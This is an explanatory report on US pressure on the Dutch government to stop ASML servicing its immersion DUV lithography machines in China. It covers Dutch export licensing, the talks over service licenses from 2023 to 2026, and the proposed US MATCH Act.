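# US pressure on the Netherlands over ASML's servicing of DUV chipmaking machines in China

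## What does servicing a chipmaking machine involve, and when does it need a Dutch license?

ASML, a Dutch company based in Veldhoven, makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers that are then cut into chips. It dominates that market, and Chinese chipmakers have bought hundreds of its machines. The machines run for many years and need spare parts, software and skilled maintenance throughout. A government that wants to limit what Chinese factories can make can therefore block new machines or stop ASML from servicing those already installed. The United States has pressed the Dutch government to do both, adding servicing to its demands in 2024. The effect of stopping service would depend on what the work involves and which parts of it Dutch export law covers.

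### From deep ultraviolet light to a 7-nanometer chip

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, and a lens projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. How fine the image can be depends on the wavelength of the light and the numerical aperture of the lens, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens brings to a focus. In the Dutch export rules, the formula for the smallest printable feature is 0.25 times the wavelength, divided by the numerical aperture.

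The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. With air between lens and wafer, the aperture stays below 1 (about 0.93 in ASML's best "dry" machines), and the formula gives a smallest feature of 52 nanometers. Immersion DUV machines put a film of water in the gap, which raises the aperture to as much as 1.35 and shrinks the smallest feature to about 36 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the generation after DUV, use light of 13.5 nanometers and can print features of about 10 nanometers. According to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship its best EUV machines to Chinese customers. Those customers have to work with immersion DUV.

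The "7" in a 7-nanometer chip is the name of a generation and doesn't correspond to any measurement. The densest wires on such a chip repeat about every 40 nanometers, but a single immersion exposure can only print lines that repeat every 72 nanometers or so (a 36-nanometer line, then a 36-nanometer gap). Chipmakers get around this limit with multipatterning. They split one dense pattern into two or more sparse ones, print the first, and then send the same wafer back through the machine to print the next one in the gaps.

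The difficulty is alignment, which engineers call overlay. If the second set of lines lands a few nanometers off, some wires end up too close together and some chips fail. Each extra exposure adds another chance of misalignment. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in September 2024 that Chinese chipmakers would manage to make 7-nanometer, 5-nanometer and eventually 3-nanometer chips on DUV machines. Reuters reported that he also said the share of working chips would fall at each step, until making them showed engineering skill but made no economic sense.

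The models in dispute, from least to most capable, are the NXT:1970i, 1980i, 2000i, 2050i and 2100i. All five are immersion machines with the same smallest feature size by the formula above. They differ mainly in overlay, with the later models aligning more accurately. The Dutch rules set one overlay threshold at 1.50 nanometers, which covers the 2000i and its successors, and a second at 2.40 nanometers, which adds the 1970i and 1980i. Those two are roughly in the middle of ASML's product range. They attracted attention after Chinese firms such as the large chipmaker SMIC used machines of this kind to make advanced chips.

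### What wears out, and who puts it right

A machine that has to align one pattern with another to within a nanometer or two, on thousands of wafers a day, needs servicing to stay that accurate.

The light comes from a laser that sends electrical discharges through a gas containing argon and fluorine. The discharges erode the electrodes and the gas degrades, so technicians refresh the gas often and occasionally replace the whole discharge chamber. The ultraviolet light slowly damages the optics it passes through. The assembly that holds the water in place under the lens has to keep out bubbles and particles, because either can cause a defect in the printed pattern. The wafer table wears where wafers touch it, and an uneven table bends the wafer slightly, which spoils focus and overlay. The machine's motors, hoses, pumps and position sensors also fail, as they do in other machines.

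Other faults involve no broken part. The lens warms up in use and changes shape slightly, and sensors shift as they age. To correct for these changes, an engineer calibrates the machine by printing test patterns, measuring how far they landed from their intended positions, and entering corrections that the software applies to later wafers. Engineers usually have to recalibrate after replacing a major part, because the new part never sits exactly where the old one did. Software updates fix faults in the control programs, and some upgrades make a machine faster or more accurate than it was on delivery.

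A factory's own technicians can do much of the routine work, but diagnosis is harder. The same overlay error might come from the table, the lens, a sensor or the correction software, and ASML can tell these apart using its diagnostic programs, design documents and experience with many other machines. It also controls the supply of parts that nobody else makes, many of which are returned, repaired and used again. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* puts the reuse rate of parts returned from the field and the factory at 90%. A customer cut off from this supply would lose repaired parts as well as new ones.

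ASML took in €8.2 billion from service and upgrades worldwide in 2025, a quarter of its €32.7 billion in sales. Service and upgrade revenue rose 26.2% from 2024, which ASML's *2025 Annual Report* attributes mainly to more installed machines, heavier use by some customers and upgrades to EUV machines.

Neither ASML's statement on the Dutch rules nor the government's explanatory notes to them give a figure for how fast a machine declines without servicing. The speed must depend on what fails first. A dead laser stops a machine the same day. Drift is slower, and a factory making simple chips could tolerate it for far longer than one that prints three or four exposures on top of each other. A stock of spare parts would postpone a shutdown from a dead laser but help less with drift.

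### What the Dutch rule covers

Until September 2023, none of these immersion machines needed a Dutch export license. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the trade minister, had announced the license requirement that March in a letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She would have preferred an international control through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which some forty countries agree on lists of sensitive goods. But Wassenaar works by consensus, Russia is a member, and she thought agreement unlikely, so the Netherlands made its own list. The EU's regulation on dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses) lets a member state, on grounds of public security, require a license for items outside the common EU list (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021).

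The Dutch list took effect on 1 September 2023. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, forbids anyone to export advanced chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands without a license from the minister. For lithography, it first covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometers or better, which means the 2000i and later. The Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) added machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometers, which brought in the 1970i and 1980i from 7 September 2024.

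The list covers most servicing without using the word, because its definition of the equipment includes "specially designed" parts and accessories, software specially designed for the machine's use, and technology necessary for that use. This caused some confusion in September 2024 about whether the government was planning a separate restriction on service. AJOT (2024), a transport trade journal, reported the foreign ministry's clarification that there was no extra restriction, but that ASML did need a license for spare parts and software updates, including those for machines it had already sold. Reinette Klever, by then the trade minister, repeated the point to parliament a few weeks later in her answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024). She wrote that the government controls the export of service in the form of specially designed parts, software and technology.

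The Dutch list does not include an engineer's labor alone. If an ASML engineer flies to Shanghai and realigns a component with tools the factory already owns, nothing on the list has left the Netherlands. EU law classes such work separately as "technical assistance", which expressly includes repairs and maintenance. It needs a license under much narrower conditions, chiefly when the authorities have told the provider that the equipment may serve weapons of mass destruction, or a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2011), the explanatory memorandum to the Dutch Strategic Services Act, also treats technical assistance and the transfer of software or technology as separate kinds of service. When Klever gave the chip rule a second legal basis in that act in 2025, she used the paragraph on transfers of technology and software, as the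 government had explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2024).

The gap is probably narrower than it looks. All but fairly simple visits require a diagnostic program, a manual or a conversation with specialists in Veldhoven. That help can count as an export, because the EU definition includes sending software or technology abroad electronically and even describing technology over the telephone.

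The list also excludes general-purpose parts, such as standard pumps and ordinary cable, because they are not specially designed for a lithography machine. The regulation does not define "specially designed", however, so exporters and customs officers would probably disagree about some parts. The authorities can still require a license for an unlisted item in an individual case, on the same military and weapons grounds.

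General notes in the common EU list exempt from licensing the minimum technology and machine-readable code needed to maintain or repair items "whose export has been authorised". The 2024 version of the Dutch list adopted those notes. They could exempt basic repair instructions for a 2000i that left the Netherlands under a license. A 1980i delivered in 2020 needed no license, so on a plain reading its export was never authorised and the exemption does not apply. The notes do not exempt physical parts.

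Two later amendments affect servicing. Since 1 April 2025, the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) has required a license for equipment that raises a controlled machine's output by 1% or more, including upgrades that might otherwise have passed as ordinary improvements. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) records that the 2000i-and-later class moved to the common EU list on 15 November 2025, while the 1970i and 1980i stayed on the Dutch one. The Dutch list applies to exports from the Netherlands and the EU list to exports from any member state, so the difference matters for parts shipped from elsewhere in Europe.

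### How a license works, and why its end date matters

ASML can export items that require a license if it gets approval from Dutch Customs, which issues licenses on the minister's behalf. In its application, ASML states what it wants to send, where, and to which end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a declaration about the end use. Officials judge each application individually. Schreinemacher's letter set three aims for these decisions: preventing undesirable end uses such as military ones, avoiding unwanted strategic dependence in the long run, and keeping Dutch technological leadership. According to Klever, officials estimate the risk from the nature of the goods, the stated end use and the end user, and they decide on security grounds without considering the commercial consequences of a particular refusal.

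The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the rule "country-neutral". The license requirement applies equally to shipments to Taiwan and Shanghai, but the licensing decisions are less neutral. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (2024), Geoffrey van Leeuwen, then trade minister, included the country of destination among the criteria. By the time he answered, in February 2024, the government had granted a few licenses for exports to China.

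Van Leeuwen also explained that one license allows several exports during its term, which under the EU regulation is up to two years unless the national authority decides otherwise. A single service license (shorthand for an export license covering parts, software or technology for installed machines) can therefore cover many deliveries. The ministry's forecasts are consistent with this, as they would be far too low if each shipment of spare parts needed its own application. It expected 24 applications when the rule began and 20 a year afterwards for all the equipment on the list, including some that isn't for lithography. It expected the 2024 extension to add nine at the start and five a year afterwards.

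This is why a license's expiry date matters. When a license expires, everything that moved under it has to stop unless the government has granted another. The minister can also revoke a license early, including on grounds of foreign and security policy, but would have to defend that decision. Letting a license lapse requires no new rule or announcement, and the government does not comment on individual licenses anyway. Amending the list doesn't have the same effect, since the 2024 and 2025 amendments left existing licenses in force for the rest of their term. These differences explain the interest in reports, in August 2024, that the Dutch government planned to let ASML's service licenses for China expire at the end of that year.

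### One part, shipped twice

Suppose a Chinese factory needs two units of a part that ASML designed only for the NXT:1980i, one in August 2024 and one in October.

In August the Dutch list covered only machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometers or less. The 1980i was outside it, so its parts were too, and ASML needed no Dutch license for them. (A part specially designed for the 2000i would have needed one since the previous September.) It is less clear whether 1980i parts needed an American license. The United States had been restricting shipments of the 1970i and 1980i since October 2023, arguing that they contain American parts. But ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) describes the American requirement as applying to shipments of the machines. For a spare part on its own, the need for a license would have depended on the part's American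 content and on which factory was to receive it.

By October the Dutch list included the 1980i and its specially designed parts, so ASML needed a Dutch license for them. A license for 2000i parts would not have been enough, because it covered a different entry on the list. For complete 1970i and 1980i machines, ASML now applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government. The Dutch change did not by itself remove any US claim to control the part based on its content.

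If the factory had ordered both parts in August and stored one, it could have fitted the second in October without a new Dutch license, because that part would already have left the Netherlands.

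## What did the United States ask for, and did the Dutch let the service licenses expire?

Most of the evidence about the talks comes from unnamed officials, because the Dutch government treats its conversations with Washington as confidential. Ministers and ASML have also spoken on the record, but mostly about the license requirement and seldom about the American request.

### From an open question to a revoked license

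When Liesje Schreinemacher announced the license requirement in March 2023, she had not decided whether ASML could keep servicing the machines it had already sold in China. "Those details still need to be worked out," she told reporters the next day, according to Reuters' *ASML, China customers haunted by uncertainty on new Dutch chip export rules* (2023). ASML said it was waiting for more information. Schreinemacher did say that the government would decide on licenses case by case and would not follow instructions from Washington. Her successors have continued to say that licenses are decided case by case.

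Bloomberg's *ASML Faces Tighter Dutch Restrictions on Servicing Chip Equipment in China* (2023) gave a more specific account that July. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the new rules would forbid ASML from maintaining or repairing controlled machines, or supplying parts for them, without government approval. This was roughly right, except that the rule did not cover engineers' labor.

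On 1 January 2024, ASML announced in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had partially revoked a license to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines in 2023, which affected a small number of customers in China. This was the first public sign that the government would take back a permission. The license covered new machines, so servicing was unaffected, but the revocation showed that the government was willing to cut off some Chinese customers and not others, as it could also do with service licenses.

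A member of parliament asked Geoffrey van Leeuwen, then trade minister, whether the Americans had requested the revocation and what they had promised in return. In his February 2024 answers, published by the Tweede Kamer, he declined to discuss individual licenses or the content of talks with allies. He said only that a risk assessment can lead the government to allow an export, refuse it, or revise an earlier decision.

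### What Estevez wanted

Alan Estevez ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the US Commerce Department. At a press conference on 27 March 2024, he confirmed that the United States was asking allies to stop their companies from servicing certain chipmaking tools in China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Pushing Allies to Stop Servicing Advanced Chip Tools in China* (2024), the request concerned servicing under contracts that predated the American rules of October 2023. Estevez wanted allies to stop servicing "key components", which he declined to name, but saw no point in trying to restrict "routine servicing" that Chinese companies could do themselves. When a reporter asked whether countries such as the Netherlands had the legal authority to do this, he said that was among the things the governments were working through.

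Confusion about Dutch law at the time makes his answer easier to understand. Reuters reported that same week that Dutch rules did not restrict the servicing of machines Chinese customers had already bought, but the foreign ministry later said that exports for servicing had needed a license since 2023. Both were partly right, because the requirement covered the 2000i and later models from 2023 but the 1970i and 1980i only from September 2024.

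On the day Estevez spoke, China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, met van Leeuwen, and the Chinese ministry afterwards urged the Netherlands to "support companies in fulfilling their contractual obligations", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Tells Netherlands to Continue Servicing Chip Tools, Pushes Back on Controls* (2024).

Estevez was due in the Netherlands on 8 April to meet Dutch officials and ASML executives. The foreign ministry confirmed the meeting but not the agenda. Two unnamed people told Freifeld, Alper and Sterling of Reuters that he would press for an end to servicing of some tools in China. One of them said he might also ask for a longer list of Chinese factories that could not receive Dutch equipment. Lim (2024), in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*, wrote that the request covered sensitive machines that ASML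 had sold before the Dutch controls took full effect in January 2024.

The United States wanted the Dutch to match its own rules. It had barred American toolmakers from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese factories since October 2022, and its officials were applying a presumption of denial, meaning they would refuse license applications unless there was a special reason to grant them. In an August letter, two Democratic lawmakers, Lofgren and Padilla (2024), complained that allies had "much more lenient licensing regimes". A Dutch license requirement with case-by-case review would still have been more lenient than the American rules, even if it covered every part ASML made.

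Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, did not answer directly when reporters asked whether his government would deny licenses for ASML's Chinese customers. He had met Xi Jinping in Beijing at the end of March and said that Dutch restrictions were meant to disrupt business as little as possible. He also called China's support for Russia a serious problem. In an analysis for Reuters, Sterling (2024) judged that the government was reluctant to make a blanket decision but would probably be slow to approve Chinese maintenance requests and quick to deny them. The foreign ministry told Reuters that it would assess Chinese applications case by case, as it did all others.

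Neither side announced a result in the weeks after the meeting. On 17 April Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told investors that there was currently no reason ASML could not service equipment it had sold to Chinese customers, according to The Edge Malaysia. A week later he told shareholders that limits on servicing were "under negotiation (between governments)" and would affect only a limited number of Chinese plants, according to a Reuters dispatch that FBOD (2024) reposted on a Dutch investors' forum. Wennink was in a position to know, and his remark to shareholders confirms that the governments were negotiating over servicing and not just exchanging views.

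The talks continued in June. Estevez met the Dutch again and then left for Japan to make a similar case, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Japan Times (2024).

### The August report and the ministry's replies

Dick Schoof succeeded Rutte as prime minister in July 2024. On 29 August Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that his government would "likely not renew certain ASML licenses" for servicing and spare parts in China when they expired at the end of the year. Those people expected the decision to cover ASML's "top-of-the-line" DUV machines. ASML and the trade ministry declined to comment. In an interview with Bloomberg that month, Schoof said only that the government was having "good negotiations" with the United States and Japan.

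Bloomberg reported that Rutte's government had resisted the American demand on servicing and argued for more time to evaluate the effect of the existing export bans. It described a change of position under Schoof after "some pressure" from Washington, including talk of unilateral American rules. In the Dutch trade press, *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) repeated the story and attributed it to Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

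When Bloomberg reported on the renewals, the Dutch list covered only the 2000i and later models, so any service licenses due to expire were for those machines, which fits the description "top-of-the-line". After adding the 1970i and 1980i on 7 September, the government also had to decide on new applications for their parts. Bloomberg's report concerned renewals, so it does not show how the government would decide those applications.

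Three days after the list grew, the foreign ministry indicated in the clarification carried by AJOT that it was not planning additional servicing restrictions. This is compatible with Bloomberg's report, since letting a license lapse requires no new rule. The ministry did not say what officials would do with the next application.

Christophe Fouquet, Wennink's successor as ASML's chief executive, said at an event in New York on 4 September that he expected the Dutch government to push back against further American restrictions. He thought the restrictions were increasingly about economics and less about security.

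On 4 October, trade minister Reinette Klever neither confirmed nor denied the report. Laurens Dassen, leader of the small pro-European party Volt, had asked her whether the government was considering or planning not to extend licenses for spare parts for machines already sold to Chinese companies. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, she responded by explaining what the license requirement covered. Dassen had also asked why the government would stop issuing the licenses. Klever answered that announcing a license requirement "does not mean" that the government no longer grants licenses. She also wrote that export control is not the same as an export ban.

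Dassen asked when Dutch officials had spoken to the Americans about licenses for spare parts, how those contacts had affected the decision, and whether Washington had offered anything in exchange. Klever said the Netherlands kept in close contact with its partners, but that she would not disclose what they discussed. She said the Netherlands shared their concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, but ultimately decided its own policy.

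Her answers are consistent with a plan to renew every license, to renew none, or no plan at all, though they rule out automatic refusal as official policy. On 18 December, less than two weeks before the reported expiry, another member asked her whether she expected further American restrictions on ASML's machines. She replied, again in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, that this was for the United States to comment on.

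### A handshake agreement and a Dutch retreat

The next account of the talks came in February 2025, in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden’s chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025). Two senior Biden officials said their administration had reached a "handshake agreement" with The Hague on limiting maintenance in China, but that the Dutch "demurred" after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. The Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

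If this is true, Bloomberg's August report could have been accurate when it appeared and wrong by the end of the year. The Dutch could have intended in August to let the licenses lapse and changed their minds in November, before the expiry date. But the only sources for this account are the two officials, both from the American side, who had some reason to present the talks as a near success that failed after they lost power. The article also did not give the terms of the agreement, such as which machines or factories it covered, or whether the Dutch were to carry it out by refusing renewals.

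It also gave no Dutch reason for drawing back. Months earlier, Frans-Paul van der Putten of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, had told Sterling that American leverage over technology exports would probably shrink if the United States reduced its role in NATO. The Dutch may therefore have wanted to see what Trump would do. They may also have seen little reason to keep an informal promise to officials who were about to leave office, since the next administration might want something different or ask for more.

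The new administration wanted limits on maintenance. Unnamed people told Hawkins and colleagues that Trump officials had recently met Dutch and Japanese counterparts about restricting engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, from maintaining equipment in China. If the Americans meant the engineers, and not only the parts and software they use, they were asking for something the Dutch list does not cover, and the Dutch government would have needed another legal basis.

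In October 2025 journalists from the Dutch television program Nieuwsuur asked the foreign ministry whether it was preparing a new regulation on the servicing of lithography machines. In replies published by the public broadcaster NOS (2025), the ministry said that it would not anticipate new or amended regulations, and otherwise restated the existing rules. When the journalists checked again in late November, the ministry said its answer still stood.

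### The licenses after December 2024

Neither ASML nor the Dutch government has said publicly whether the service licenses due to expire at the end of 2024 were renewed.

On 29 January 2025, in its first results after the expiry date, ASML kept its sales forecast for the year at €30 billion to €35 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch chip giant ASML reports 2024 net profit dip but solid orders* (2025). Wennink had told shareholders the previous April that servicing limits would not significantly affect results between 2025 and 2030, because so few plants were involved. If he was right, the unchanged forecast does not show whether ASML kept its licenses.

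ASML's annual reports also give little evidence of whether the Dutch let the service licenses expire. Sterling (2025), summarizing the 2024 report, wrote that a growing number of entities in China were subject to restrictions. American and Dutch rules can both restrict a customer, so the growth doesn't show what The Hague did about servicing. Service revenue rose in 2025, and ASML's CFO expected more growth in 2026 (*Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*), but these figures cover the whole company, including work on EUV machines outside China.

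In March 2025, ASML corrected reports that it planned to build a new maintenance center in Beijing. It said it would instead upgrade and expand its existing operation there and continue to provide maintenance in China, according to Pandaily's *ASML*, a news item on a site that covers Chinese technology. ASML probably would not spend money on this expansion if it expected to lose most of its service work in China.

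This is good evidence that the Dutch government had not ended all of ASML's servicing in China. It is weaker evidence about the licenses, because ASML had plenty of work in China that did not depend on them. Much of the equipment it had sold there fell outside the export restrictions, and some was in factories owned by foreign companies such as SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan, which were more likely to get licenses. Even for listed machines, some parts and labor needed no license. The government might also have renewed licenses for some Chinese customers and refused them for others, as it had done with new machines a year earlier.

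In November 2025, Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had shipped items without a license in 2024 to five Chinese customers that the program linked to the defense industry. One item, a component for adjusting a chipmaking machine, went to a research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. ASML replied, in correspondence published by NOS (2025), that the items were older, generic parts and materials that needed no license, but it would not comment on the customers. The foreign ministry told Nieuwsuur that some parts are not controlled, even though a machine cannot run without them, because they are widely available and controlling them would not work.

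In a second reply, ASML said it exports only machines and parts that need no license or have a valid one from the Dutch government. The statement covers all of its exports and would be true whether or not the government had renewed the service licenses.

The Dutch foreign ministry publishes a monthly list of the licenses it has granted for dual-use goods, and told Nieuwsuur that the list is complete. It granted 740 for China in the five years to October 2025, a total that includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. It does not disclose refusals. An entry for lithography parts bound for China in early 2025 would suggest a renewal, but confirming it would require showing that the license was ASML's and that it replaced one that had expired. The lack of such an entry would be harder to interpret, because the government might have refused an application, still been considering one, or never received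 one.

The other claims about ASML's dealings with governments come from a Dutch book about the company by the journalists Diederik Baazil and Cagan Koc, published in November 2025. Koc also helped report the account of the handshake agreement. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) called statements in the book "highly inaccurate". It denied that the company had offered to act on behalf of any government or had willingly broken any agreement with the Dutch or American governments. The statement does not mention the service licenses, so it is not evidence for or against the reports about them.

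In 2026 the Americans were still trying to stop the servicing. Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act that April, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) said in October that the bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing machines in China. In June, trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill could stop companies from maintaining machines they had already delivered unless they had a license, with applications refused by default (*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026). He contrasted this with Dutch policy, under which officials still judged each application on its merits.

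This and the Biden officials' account of a Dutch retreat make it more likely than not that ASML kept service licenses for at least some Chinese customers after 2024. Any renewal may have been short. The ministry told Nieuwsuur that a "global" license, which covers a series of products for several end users, lasts one year, and the exporter must then apply again. The licenses that expired at the end of 2024 could have been global licenses issued about a year earlier, but neither ASML nor the ministry has said which kind the company held. If they were global licenses and the government renewed them, they would have come up for review at the end of 2025 and would again at the end of 2026.

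## Can the United States stop the servicing without Dutch consent?

The United States has no say over what Dutch Customs approves, but its export law can apply directly to a Dutch company. The US Commerce Department writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which mostly apply to goods. An item made abroad can become "subject to" them because of what it contains or how it was made. A few provisions apply to Americans instead. The department can tighten these rules without a vote in Congress, but it has not so far used them to end ASML's servicing in China. The MATCH Act would require it to act if the Dutch did not.

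### People, parts and production methods

In October 2022 the department barred "US persons" from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license, even when no American goods were involved. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone physically in the United States, and companies organized under US law. Support includes servicing, and within days ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, but Dutch engineers from Veldhoven could continue. A year later the department exempted individuals who work for companies based in certain allied countries, including the Netherlands. It could withdraw the exemption, but that would restrict only the US persons on ASML's staff.

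The next claim is based on the machines' American parts. A foreign-made machine bound for China normally comes under US rules only if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. In October 2023 the department cut that threshold to zero for machines in the class of the NXT:1970i and 1980i bound for factories making advanced chips, so a single American part was enough to bring one under US control.

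Under section 734.4(a)(3) of the regulations, the zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own export control list. The Netherlands had not listed the 1970i and 1980i when the American rule appeared. It listed them on 7 September 2024, so the exception took effect and ASML began applying for export licences to The Hague instead of Washington. The exception depends only on the listing, so the US claim would lapse even if the Dutch approved every application. The rule was also poorly suited to stopping servicing, because it governed shipments of machines, and a machine delivered in 2020 was already in China.

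The foreign direct product rule is broader. Under it, the United States claims control over a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it was made using a plant or major piece of equipment that is itself such a product. The United States used a version of this rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American tools. A lithography machine contains many chips, and nearly all chip factories use some American equipment, so a suitably worded rule could cover almost any ASML machine and most of its electronic spare parts. It would not cover an engineer's labor or a simple metal part made without any listed US technology.

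Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that US officials had told allies they were considering this rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. The officials were pressing for limits on servicing at the time, and they told the Dutch and Japanese governments that the rule was increasingly likely unless the two countries tightened their own measures.

### The Dutch exemption of December 2024

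The department expanded the rule on 2 December 2024 but exempted exports from more than thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. It issued two new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, one for equipment going to China and a few other countries and the other for equipment going to certain blacklisted companies. It set the threshold for American content at zero in both cases. It also added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist.

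ASML's shipments from the Netherlands therefore stayed under Dutch licensing, and the rules did not ban servicing by Dutch engineers. This protection is weak because it comes from an American regulation that the department can amend at any time. It also depends on the country of export, so it might not cover a spare part sent to China from Taiwan or Singapore.

### What the MATCH Act would require

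Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington state Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 13 April. Its cosponsors include Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. The two texts were nearly identical at first.

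Both bills give the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to list the equipment and factories to be controlled. The equipment list must include anything China cannot make in sufficient volume and to a comparable standard. The Senate bill defines sufficient volume as 75% of demand from China and the other countries of concern. Immersion DUV machines are on the list from the start, and the House bill adds that this holds "regardless of overlay", the measure the Dutch rules use.

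Two sets of controls would apply to this equipment. "Countrywide controls" would require a license to send listed equipment anywhere in China or to service it there, with an exception for existing foreign-owned factories. A stricter set would apply to "covered facilities". These include Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips and every site belonging to SMIC (even plants that make only simple chips), the memory chipmakers CXMT and YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei, or a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. At covered facilities, the controls would extend to any "applicable item", which can be an item with any American content or one containing a chip presumed to come from American technology or tools. That would cover many of the general-purpose parts that the Dutch list leaves out.

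The MATCH Act defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, "whether in-person or remote", and the transfer of "industry best practices for maintenance". It would therefore require a license for an engineer's labor alone, which the Dutch list does not cover.

The United States would first ask allies to adopt these controls themselves, and both original texts allow 150 days for that. An ally can comply through "other" policies that have the same practical effect. The Dutch government could therefore keep a list that doesn't mention China, but it would have to refuse all the Chinese applications and could no longer approve some on their merits. If an ally complied and later relaxed its controls, the United States would have to reimpose its own within 60 days of finding out.

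If the Dutch did not comply by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to claim jurisdiction over ASML's listed machines, require an American license for servicing at covered facilities, and prohibit shipments of applicable items to those facilities. It could control the machines directly or restrict what ASML may do with "essential components" that are already subject to US law. The second option may be more effective, because ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes DUV light sources in San Diego, and the United States could make their export to Veldhoven conditional on where ASML's finished machines and spare parts end up.

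### How the House and Senate versions differ

The House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced Baumgartner's text with a softer one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee approved the substitute, with further amendments, by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page *MATCH Act*.

| | Senate bill | House committee substitute |
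|---|---|---|
| Time for diplomacy | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Immersion DUV machines | All | Those meeting listed US technical parameters |
| Servicing at covered facilities | License required, with a policy of denial | License required |
| Chinese chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

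The difference in which machines are covered may be small. The substitute refers to entries on the US control list but requires officials to ignore one parameter in the DUV entry, apparently the one for overlay.

The Senate bill requires the department to refuse servicing licenses. The substitute sets a presumption of denial for exports, but its main clause on servicing requires only a license. A later clause requires officials to certify every year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which most naturally means the preceding standard for exports. ASML could argue that Congress meant to leave room for approvals, while the department could cite the certification to argue that the presumption of denial also covers servicing. Trade minister Sjoerdsma's warning in June that officials would refuse servicing applications by default fits the Senate bill better than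 the substitute.

The versions also differ in what happens at the deadline. Under the Senate bill, US controls take effect for a country only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially undermine US national security. Under the substitute, they take effect unless officials can certify that every allied supplier has complied. The Senate bill would give an administration a little more room to avoid a dispute with the Dutch government, although the bill's deadline comes sooner.

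### The defense bill

The sponsors' best chance of passing the bill in 2026 is through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. In June, the House Rules Committee, which decides what amendments reach the floor, received a version of the MATCH text that kept the substitute's wording on servicing. The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (ExchangeMonitor, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still compared that bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

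The MATCH Act had not become law by 5 December 2026. In late November its backers still wanted to attach it to the defense bill, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). On 5 December, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports, reported that Congress was trying to do this, with a final vote expected before the holiday recess. The article gives allies 150 days, the Senate's figure, but negotiators can change the text until the vote. If the president signed the bill just before Christmas, the Dutch would have until late May 2027 under the Senate's timetable and until late August under the committee's, before any extension.

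### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue that Dutch and Japanese companies should face the limits American companies already face. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) promises that controls would "apply uniformly to U.S. and allied countries", and says chipmaking equipment supports China's military modernization. The Office of Representative Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* presents the deadlines as diplomatic leverage. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, notes that Chinese chipmakers imported hundreds of older DUV machines because allied controls never fully matched American ones.

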